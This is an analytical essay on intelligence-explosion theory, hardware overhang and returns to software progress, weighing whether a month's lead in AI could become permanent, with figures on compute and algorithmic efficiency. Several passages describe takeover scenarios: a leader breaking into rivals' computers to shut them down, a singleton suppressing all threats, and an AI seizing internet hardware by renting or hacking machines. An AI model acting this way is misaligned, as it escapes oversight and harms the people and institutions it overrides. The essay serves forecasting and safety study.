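# Hardware Overhang and Returns to Cognitive Reinvestment: Why a Small AI Lead Might Become Permanent

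## The argument and the ideas it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, at increasing speed. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Between 2008 and 2013, a handful of researchers argued about how such a process would affect competition between AI projects, and some concluded that a very small lead could become permanent. Their case rests mostly on software. If AI programs can improve quickly on existing computers, a project that is slightly ahead can pull away without waiting for new chip factories. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) made the argument about existing computers in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, and Yudkowsky (2013) drew the conclusion about small leads in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

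Suppose two AI projects are a month apart. On 1 March the first finishes a program that does AI research as well as the project's own staff. The second will finish an equally good program on 1 April. The first project has a large data centre, so it runs ten thousand copies of its program to improve the program's design. By 1 April it has a much better program, which is already working on the next version. The second project goes through the same stages, always a month behind. If each month brings a larger improvement than the month before, the gap in ability keeps growing, until the first project can do things the second can't resist, such as breaking into its computers and switching them off.

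### The steps

For the story to come out this way, six things have to be true.

1. Spare hardware exists. When someone finishes the first capable program, the world already has enough computers to run many copies of it, or a much faster version. The usual name for this surplus is a hardware overhang.
2. Better software can get a great deal more out of that hardware. If the first program is already close to the best possible one, the leader gets more copies and nothing else.
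3. Improvements feed further improvements. Yudkowsky's term is cognitive reinvestment: using the output of thinking to make the thinker larger, faster or better designed. Without it, each project gets a single jump, a month apart, and the second catches up.
4. Research bottlenecks do not stop the process. Some work has to happen in sequence, because nobody can plan the next experiment before the last one ends, and ten thousand researchers wait for the result as long as ten do. Sandberg once listed seven candidates for the main limit on speed, which IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reprints. They include investment, experiments, the complexity of software, the supply of hardware and even the time that light takes to carry a signal.
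5. Rivals do not get hold of the gains by publication, purchase, theft or independent discovery.
6. The leader uses the gap before it closes.

How fast an explosion goes depends on spare hardware, room for better software, feedback and the absence of bottlenecks, while who ends up with the result depends on secrecy and the leader's readiness to act. Sandberg separates these questions in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). An explosion can be local (one group takes off) or global (the whole economy does), and either kind can be fast or slow. Even a very fast explosion would leave no project far ahead if every discovery reached every project within hours.

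The argument's six steps are not independent. If they were, someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance should give the whole chain about 26 percent. Yudkowsky points out that large enough returns on reinvestment would produce a single winner almost regardless of the other variables, because a rival has no time to copy a discovery that its owner can fully exploit within seconds. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how large the returns are, and much less on whether each step holds in its purest form.

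### Compute, hardware and software

Compute is computing power, which a project can use to train AI systems, run them or test ideas. Training means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a program until it does well on a large body of data. Running means using the finished program. Testing ideas means trying out a new design, usually on a small scale, to see whether it is worth a full training run. The same chips can often do all three jobs.

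A project can gain ability through hardware or software. Hardware progress means more or better chips, which requires building factories, making the chips and connecting them to a power supply. Software progress means better algorithms, data and code, which get more ability from existing chips. For example, sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, while sorting small groups and then merging them takes about 20 million. The second method lets the same computer do the job about 25,000 times more efficiently, and it can go to every computer in the world in an afternoon. But no further trick of the same kind will cut the 20 million by another factor of 25,000.

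Progress in AI is software-limited when a lack of ideas, rather than of hardware, holds it back. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected this was the case. Salamon reasoned that if they were right, hardware would keep improving in the meantime, and by the time the software arrived, machines might be able to run it at far more than human speed.

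### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow exponentially, even if they take seventy years to double. Growth is hyperbolic when each doubling takes less time than the one before, so that the curve approaches infinity at a definite date. The table compares the two, starting from an ability of 1 and a first doubling that takes twelve months. In the hyperbolic column, each later doubling takes half as long as the last.

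| Ability reached | Months needed, exponential | Months needed, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 22.5 |
| 32 | 60 | 23.25 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 23.98 |

Nobody can tell the two projects apart by counting doublings during the first year, but by the end of the second, the hyperbolic project has grown too large to measure on the same scale.

Suppose a rival is one month behind the leader on each curve. With exponential growth, the leader is about 6 percent ahead and stays 6 percent ahead for as long as the growth lasts. On the hyperbolic curve, the leader is 8 percent ahead after a year. At month 23 it has an ability of 24 against the rival's 12, and a week later it is well over twice as able. The type of growth therefore matters to the whole argument, because the leader's proportional lead widens only if the doubling time shrinks.

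The mathematics behind the table is one equation, which Sandberg takes from work on the growth of knowledge:

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

X is the level of knowledge or ability, X′ is the rate at which it rises, and g is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps in producing more. When φ is 1, growth is exponential. When φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the curve reaches infinity in finite time. The hyperbolic column uses φ = 2, which is a generous assumption. With φ = 1.1 and the same first doubling, each later doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the last, but the curve still reaches infinity after about fifteen years. Sandberg considered it the most solid result of the review that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth.

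Nothing real becomes infinite. Sandberg noted that an infinity in a growth model marks the point where the model stops applying, as infinities do in theories of gravity. A model can still describe events well for a long time before that point. But a process can also look hyperbolic for centuries and then stop, as world population did. Several researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to the population record with good results, but the population has not followed that curve since about 1970.

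### Who argued what

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. The 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", grew out of talks from October 1962 and January 1963, and Good finished the text in May 1964, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In its central argument, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, in a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from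 Irving John Good’s*.

Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements might be slight and shrink towards nothing. To rule this out, Good needs something like what the philosopher David Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis: among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good does not defend this assumption. He also considers only one machine, with no rivals, so his argument has no bearing on leads.

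Forty-five years later there was still little mathematics to settle the matter. Sandberg, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine different meanings of the word "singularity" in use, and many equations for accelerating economies, populations and technologies. A 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff came about as close as any to Good's idea. In it, money buys computing power, computing power adds artificial workers to the community of computer scientists, and a larger community shortens the time in which computing power per dollar doubles. Starting from a doubling time of four years, the model reaches infinity in under five years with generous spending, and in a little over twenty-one with a hundredth of the money. But the artificial workers grow in number without becoming cleverer, and their work makes hardware cheaper. Sandberg concluded that there was "a notable lack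 of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur", and thought this was perhaps the most important problem in the field and also the hardest, because it seemed to require understanding minds beyond the human, or at least bounding what they could do.

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had debated the question of leads two years before, in blog posts in late 2008. The institute later published the posts as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson began with an imaginary company named UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve the tools again, and keeps the results to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

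The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed without taking over anything. Hanson's explanation was that most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky's reply emphasized "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. One failed team is weak evidence about AI, since Engelbart's tools didn't change the brains of the people using them. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss, because if AI progress also consists of thousands of minor improvements scattered over many laboratories,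 no single project will hold most of them.

Shulman and Sandberg gave their talk in October 2010, at a philosophy and computing conference in Munich. They were responding to a forecast that cheap hardware will soon match the human brain, that the software will follow within two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. They concluded that if the software comes late, hardware will have accumulated in the meantime and the intelligence explosion will be abrupt. In Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), "strong first-mover advantages" appear once, in a list of reasons why an abrupt explosion would be dangerous, alongside unprepared societies and the temptation to cut corners on safety. The summary does not cover how large a lead would have to be or how long it would last.

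In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published a survey, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which Yudkowsky recommended as a compact overview. Yudkowsky's own report, published in 2013, opens with Sandberg's complaint about missing models and proposes that researchers fill the gap by studying the returns on cognitive reinvestment. It uses a number k, borrowed from nuclear physics, for how much further improvement each improvement triggers. In the report's "extremely local takeoff" scenario, the nearest competitor is seven days behind when the leader's abilities rise sharply. The seven-day lead becomes a large technological gap, and the leader can shut down or restrict any competitor. Yudkowsky presented this as one end of a range, with an "extremely global takeoff" at the other, and leaned towards the local end.

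### What "beyond reach" means

The outcome of Yudkowsky's local scenario is a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine that interfered with almost nothing. Bostrom had already written that an agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. With good enough surveillance and security technology, a singleton might then last forever, which would make the lead permanent in the strict sense.

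In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Someone with that advantage could create a singleton, but might choose not to. In the online reading group that Katja Grace ran on the book (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one participant suggested that the United States may have held such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb and chosen not to use it. Another doubted that the advantage was decisive, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and the bombing of a few cities would not have defeated it. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside it would have found it hard to dominate the world that way. An AI project with a month's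 lead would start out much more like the small group than like the United States.

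## How late software leaves spare hardware

Shulman and Sandberg attribute the forecast of human-level AI before 2060 to the roboticist Hans Moravec, Solomonoff and the novelist Vernor Vinge, and they thought the argument for it had a gap. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives later dates: cheap brain-scale processors by about 2040, human-level AI within another thirty years, and an intelligence explosion by 2070. Both versions assume that cheap hardware will lead to the software needed for human-level AI.

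### Does hardware bring software?

On Moravec's account in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), AI software lags because researchers can't afford to experiment on powerful machines, and it catches up once they can. The best experimental supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), against the 100 million or so that he thought would match a brain. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when millions of ordinary humans were available cheaply. He expected the owners to keep such machines for physical simulations, leaving AI researchers to wait for prices to fall.

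Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected the hardware for a machine with human-level ability in a particular field to cost about $100,000 by 2005, but thought the machine itself could arrive anywhere between 2001 and 2055. If it arrived in 2055, hardware would have had another fifty years to improve. At the four-year doubling time Solomonoff used elsewhere, $100,000 would by then buy enough computing power for nearly 6,000 such machines.

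Critics usually attack the middle step. Sandberg cites Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers for the point that having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing what program to run on it. Much of the Munich talk therefore reviewed evidence on whether better hardware had improved the performance of AI programs. Sandberg and Shulman found that in many fields the two were only weakly linked. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger bodies of data. They had also drawn more clever people into computer science. But better software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

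That last comparison is loose, since nobody has a unit for measuring a billionfold gain in intelligence, but it was enough for Sandberg's purpose. If the link is weak, software might arrive long after the hardware is ready, which raises the question of what happens to the hardware in the meantime.

### Early software and late software

Sandberg assumes that an AI's effective intelligence rises in proportion to the fast hardware its owners give it. The owners can use extra hardware to run the program faster, run a larger version, or run more copies.

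Suppose first that hardware is the limit. Researchers know roughly how to write the program, but it needs a bigger computer than anyone can afford. The first group that can afford to run one copy will have hardly anything left for a second. Sandberg imagined such a project running on a future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer that IBM was then preparing for an American weapons laboratory. The project's AI can help with research, but the number of AIs grows only as fast as the supply of hardware. At the start, that supply grows at the pace of Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

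Now suppose that software is the limit. The hardware for one copy becomes affordable, but nobody knows what to run on it. Chips keep improving for years. When someone has the right idea, their project can run many copies on the first day.

Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and in 2030 a project can afford just enough hardware to run one copy of a human-level program. If the program exists in 2030, the project can run one copy then and two copies in 2032. If the program does not exist until 2050, the price of computing power will have halved ten times, and the same budget will run 2¹⁰, or 1,024, copies at once. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If computing power per dollar doubled every three years, the project could run only about 100 copies after the same delay.

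How much difference 1,024 copies would make depends on how much work it took to get that far. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, had already set this out two years before the Munich talk, as a contribution to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The essay is about brain emulations, which are programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain, but the reasoning also fits other AI. It uses three quantities:

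s′ = h · e(s)

Here s is the stock of knowledge, measured in the researcher-years that people or emulations have put into improving the design, and s′ is the rate at which it grows. The project's hardware is h, and e is the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The program gets more efficient as knowledge accumulates, so e rises with s. Spare hardware multiplies the whole right-hand side. It lets the project do more research now and makes each later efficiency gain worth more, because the gain applies to more machines.

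Suppose a thousand people worked for ten years to produce the first human-level program, so s is 10,000 researcher-years. The table shows how long the copies would take to do that much work again if the program never got more efficient.

| Years between affordable hardware and working software | Copies on the same budget | Time to add 10,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 years |
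| 10 | 32 | about 310 years |
| 20 | 1,024 | 9.8 years |
| 30 | 32,768 | 3.7 months |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 days |

By this measure, a twenty-year delay only roughly doubles the staff of a project with a thousand employees. Shulman thought a government-backed project with a large share of the country's server farms could immediately run "many millions of copies." Shulman also thought steady growth unlikely, because maintaining any given doubling time requires e to rise with s in one particular way, which differs for every value of h. With too little hardware, progress slows to a crawl, but with ten times more it accelerates explosively. The last column of the table assumes that a million copies working for half a week achieve as much as a thousand people working for ten years. Anyone who thinks software is slow because its steps must be done in sequence will doubt that assumption.

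### Can late software arrive smoothly?

From these two cases, Sandberg concluded that an optimist about software should expect human-level AI early, followed by an intelligence explosion that at first grows about as fast as hardware does. A pessimist should expect human-level AI late, followed by a very sharp explosion. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one.

Software that arrives late can still arrive gradually. Before anyone has a program that does AI research as well as an expert, someone will probably have one that does a tenth of the work, and then one that does half. Each of these can use the same spare hardware. By the time the expert-level program arrives, weaker programs may already be running on most of the machines and have made many of the easier discoveries. Spare hardware produces a jump only if a small change to the program turns it from something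 of little use into an expert.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) offers some evidence for such a threshold. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA and have broadly similar brains, but only humans built a civilisation. This could mean that general intelligence becomes far more powerful once its last component is in place. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages split millions of years ago, which left time for many separate adaptations.

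So far AI research has changed in quick steps rather than one sudden jump. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Those five months are much less time than Moore's law takes to double the number of transistors on a chip.

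### Where the phrase comes from

*Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from December 2008, used the term "hardware overhang" before the Munich talk and applied it to the speed of processors. A typical chip of the time performed two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, a ratio of twenty million to one. Yudkowsky suspected that a mid-sized cluster of computers, correctly programmed, could think much faster than a person even if it had less total computing power than the brain. One reader objected that the brain does a great deal of useful work in parallel, more like a graphics chip than an ordinary processor. AI has since developed mainly on graphics chips and similar hardware, which supports the objection.

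The post also considers hardware that an AI might obtain for itself. A program running on a thousand processors could multiply its resources several thousand times within minutes by renting more processors or breaking into badly defended computers on the internet. *Future technology* (Wood, 2011) quotes an April 2011 talk in which Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, combined the two ideas. Tallinn said that every year without the right algorithm adds to "a massive hardware overhang", so the first AI will probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needs, and will have all the other computers on the internet to take over.

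*The Intelligence Explosion*, a 2011 account by Salamon and Nick Bostrom, cites the Munich paper and adds an economic limit on copying. Digital minds can keep buying access to more hardware until another copy would earn less than its computing costs, so the size of the overhang depends on what AI work is worth. Salamon and Bostrom thought that most of the possible scenarios were fairly rapid takeoffs. Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 survey describes much the same process under the name "computing overhang", with AIs spreading across existing machines until they outnumber people.

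AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* emphasises the machines already in place, while LessWrong's *Computing overhang* emphasises new algorithms that use those machines far more efficiently than older ones. Both describe a ratio of the hardware that people can turn over to AI to the hardware that one copy needs. In Sandberg's analysis, the years of waiting for software increase the hardware available. A discovery that lets the program run on less hardware reduces what each copy needs, and it can come at any time, even long after the first copy is working.

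### What to do about a late breakthrough

Sandberg drew some policy options from the analysis, without much confidence in any of them. If AI makes little progress apart from an occasional significant advance, software is probably the limiting factor, and it might be worth having institutions ready for an unexpected breakthrough. Preparations could include researchers who recognise the risk, incentives to restrict the spread of the technology and limit arms races, and perhaps even a deliberate slowing of Moore's law. But most groups would not see the breakthrough coming, and few would pay to maintain elaborate protections against something that seems unlikely. Sandberg also doubted that anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

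The alternative is to prevent the overhang from building up. AI researchers could try to overcome the software limits early, but nobody has done so yet, which suggests it is hard. They could also try to speed up brain emulation, since it depends more on scanning and computing power than on understanding how thought works. But if neuroscience proved to be the slow part, spare hardware would accumulate for emulations as it does for AI. If emulation instead taught researchers enough about cognition to build AI directly, Sandberg would have counted that as relatively good news, because hardware would still be scarce.

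One argument for developing AI faster is that it avoids an overhang later. If developers always use a large share of the world's computing power to run the most capable AI of the day, no single discovery can suddenly release thousands of powerful AIs, and society has time to adapt. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this reasoning to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. It rejects the argument because an AI that at first needs a significant part of the world's computers might still discover algorithms that let a thousand faster ones run on the same machines. There is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb. Altman also went on to build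 far more hardware, which seems inconsistent with a worry about having too much of it. Whatever his motives were, racing leads to more hardware, because success in AI attracts money that is spent on chips.

### What happened instead

Events appear at first sight to have followed Sandberg's hardware case. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes a decade in which developers have built ever-larger models as soon as they could train and run them at an acceptable cost. They have not left chips idle while waiting for ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, 2026). Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

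This pace is faster than in the 2010 analysis, where growth in the hardware case was expected to follow Moore's law. A fourfold increase each year multiplies a computing budget by 1,024 in five years, while the falling price of chips in the earlier example took twenty years to do the same. Investors can't keep that up indefinitely, but while they do, progress can still be fast when hardware is the limit.

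With current methods, training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy, so when training ends, the same machines can run many copies. Sandberg's other inference has therefore held up less well. He reasoned that if the first AI takes all the hardware a project can afford, little should be left for more copies, which would be true if running the program, rather than training it, were the main demand on hardware.

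A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about three times as many arithmetic operations per token as running does, because the computer has to work out how to adjust the model as well as process each token. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in ninety days. With the same number of operations, the same machines could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next ninety days, or 500 billion a day. If a researcher's daily work comes to 500,000 tokens, that is the daily work of a million researchers. The true figure would be lower, perhaps several times lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

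So the hardware can be fully occupied before the AI exists and still run a huge number of copies afterwards. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the same point to argue against racing, since even a world with no idle computers gets an overhang on the day a training run finishes. Human-level AI could therefore expand suddenly even if it arrives early, at the limit of what its developer can afford. Sandberg expected such an expansion only from late software.

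More computing power exists outside the training clusters. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from estimates that the world's hardware could perform 10²⁹ operations a year or somewhat more. It then divides that figure by ten, because nobody could in practice reassign all that hardware to AI. The result is still far more than Google needed to train Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023.

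### How many workers the hardware could run

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and used around 44 percent of it to run models rather than to train them or do experiments. That share could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. One token from GPT-5, the company's leading model at the time, probably took 100 to 600 billion operations, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from the number of messages ChatGPT was sending, and got about 20 trillion.

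The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may be worth more than a token from GPT-5. In tests by the evaluation organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI would have the equivalent of between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million people.

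In September 2026, Chan and 21 colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, used the same approach to estimate how many AI researchers one developer could sustain. They took a figure of 10¹³ tokens a day for OpenAI and divided it by 500,000, the average number of tokens models had written in attempts of up to eight hours at a set of AI research problems. That gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million, and they state in their main text that one developer could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers".

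| Basis for one worker's day | Requirement | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| AI research problems (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |
| Software tasks (Epoch AI) | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of the brain (Epoch AI) | 10¹⁵ operations a second | about 100,000 |

The last row uses the method of Moravec's generation, which counts a computer as human-level when it performs as many operations as a brain. It gives by far the lowest number, because a language model processes a day's worth of tokens with much less arithmetic than a brain supposedly performs in a day. Even 100,000 would be a lot, though, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories have around 10,000 staff in total, not all of them researchers. Two million expert copies could work as many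 hours in under two days as that staff works in a year.

These estimates assume models as good as top researchers, but the token counts come from weaker models. On the benchmark that Chan and colleagues used, human experts given eight hours still narrowly beat the best AI agents, so 500,000 tokens may be too few for a day of expert work.

The machines in these calculations are also busy answering customers' questions, so a developer that wants millions of researchers has to turn customers away. Hanson raised this objection in reply to Shulman in 2008. A company that uses its own artificial workers gives up the money it could have earned by renting them out, so he argued that owning cheap ones makes it rich without giving it a special advantage in research. Shulman answered that the only project that knows how to make such workers gets far more research for its money than anyone else, and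 that it might do better to keep its monopoly and improve the design before selling anything. A developer is unlikely to move all its machines to research, but a tenth of them would still run 2 million researchers on the central estimate of Chan and colleagues, and rivals of similar size could do the same.

Chan and colleagues also assume that an expert-level system costs about as much to run as the systems of 2026. The first one might cost much more, especially if it has to think for a long time about each problem. If it cost a hundred times as much, the developer could run only 200,000 researchers instead of 20 million. That number might recover quickly. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and at that rate a hundredfold difference would disappear in less than two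 years. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, but much of the rest comes from better software, which can let the developer run more copies on machines it already owns.

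## How much software alone can gain on the same hardware

To keep pulling ahead without new chips, a leading project needs software that improves by large factors on the machines it already has. When Yudkowsky made the case in 2013, some of the best evidence came from chess, because programmers had worked on the game since the 1950s and it has an accepted measure of strength, the Elo rating, that can be tracked over decades.

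### Old and new chess programs

Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM chess supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a desktop program from about a decade later. Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion operations a second and played at a rating of about 2,700. Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion operations a second, which made it about 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing power.

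The factor of five is unreliable because the 11.8 billion operations leave out Deep Blue's 480 special-purpose chess chips. With the chips, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) gives a figure of 9.2 million for the desktop computer behind one of the main rating lists. By that count, Deep Blue had more than twenty times the hardware of a desktop, so correcting for the chips makes the software gain look larger. The ratings are a weaker part of the comparison, because Deep Blue played few games, mostly against people, while Rybka earned its rating against other programs.

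A cleaner test is to run the same program on slower hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) used 10,000 simulated matches to compare Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, with slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs. Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level, an Elo rating of 2,850, on roughly the equivalent of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. With better software, an ordinary computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated that the software gain was equal to a little over ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

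Hippke kept the memory constant, which makes the old machines look better than they were. The gain from software shrank on even slower machines, and Hippke guessed that it would never exceed a factor of 1,000. Programs based on neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, also did worse on old hardware. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium.

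The chess programmer Bob Hyatt got a smaller figure by running two versions of the program Crafty on the same computer. The 2010 version was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version. Hardware had become about a thousand times faster over the same period, and Hyatt's experiments suggested that each doubling of speed added about 80 points, or 800 in all. He thought both the 360 and the 800 were too high but expected their ratio to hold. VandeWettering (2014) calculated in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* that software had contributed about a third of the total improvement. At 80 points per doubling, a gain of 360 points is equivalent to using a machine about 23 times faster.

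### Six kinds of problem

Chess might be unusual, so *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records from six fields: logical satisfiability problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. In some cases Grace could compare programs on identical hardware. In others, she subtracted what faster computers had probably contributed from the total improvement.

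The satisfiability data were the most thorough. Solving a satisfiability problem means finding out whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and researchers hold competitions to do this quickly. Three competitions between 2007 and 2011 produced 190,074 timings on fixed hardware. The programs improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, so they took between five and fourteen years to double in speed. But some programs for mixed integer programming, a method for planning problems such as production schedules, roughly doubled in speed every year. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one "stone" (the game's unit of handicap) a year over three decades. Hardware was responsible for around half of the gain in each case.

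Overall, Grace found that software had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. That is a lot, since hardware was improving exponentially. But she warned that her sample was probably optimistic, because people write reports about fast-improving algorithms and set up benchmarks for things that are easy to measure. The slower figure came from the competitions, whose organisers had chosen their tests in advance, while the planning programs attracted attention after they had improved.

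Grace also found that most improvements were small and added up to a fairly smooth curve over the years. This supports Hanson's point about small insights and makes it less likely that a group could get far ahead with a single lucky insight.

### Exponential effort and linear ratings

In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten objected that large gains in efficiency might still be worth little. For over thirty years, chess hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially, yet the best programs' ratings had risen only linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence will make it only linearly better at designing its successor. Felten calculated that if intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows over time T like T log T, which is barely faster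 than linear growth.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration also required exponentially more computing power. Yudkowsky had listed this argument in 2013 as the case for an "intelligence fizzle", in which k stays below 1 and self-improvement peters out.

The usual reply is that the Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to one, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above should score a hundred times as much. Chess programs have historically gained fifty points a year, which multiplies the odds by 1.33 every year. The straight line in Felten's graph becomes an exponential curve if the vertical axis shows odds instead of ratings. Grace had made the general point that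 progress that slows on one measure always speeds up on some other measure.

The reply implies faster growth than T log T, but not an explosion. On Hyatt's figure of 80 rating points per doubling of speed, doubling a program's speed multiplies its odds of winning by 1.58, so the odds grow as roughly the two-thirds power of speed. If intelligence fed back into its own growth at that rate, it would rise as about the cube of time, and each doubling would still take longer than the one before.

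Neither ratings nor odds measure how quickly a better machine could design the next one. Grace suggested measuring the output of research in the same units as its inputs. For AI, that means measuring how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. If it needs one-sixth of the compute, the new method is equivalent to having six times as many chips. This comparison doesn't depend on what a rating point is worth.

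### How fast AI software improves

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this approach to image recognition. AlexNet was a neural network that set a new standard for the task in 2012. By 2019, developers could train a program to the same accuracy with 44 times less compute. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

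*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a software gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. It based this on a statistical analysis of more than 200 published models that differed in size, data and design.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, brought the measurement closer to the present. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its software b:

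C = a · ln F + b

The number a measures how much ability increases with compute. The estimate comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same methods at several sizes within each generation. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute a developer needed to reach the same ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

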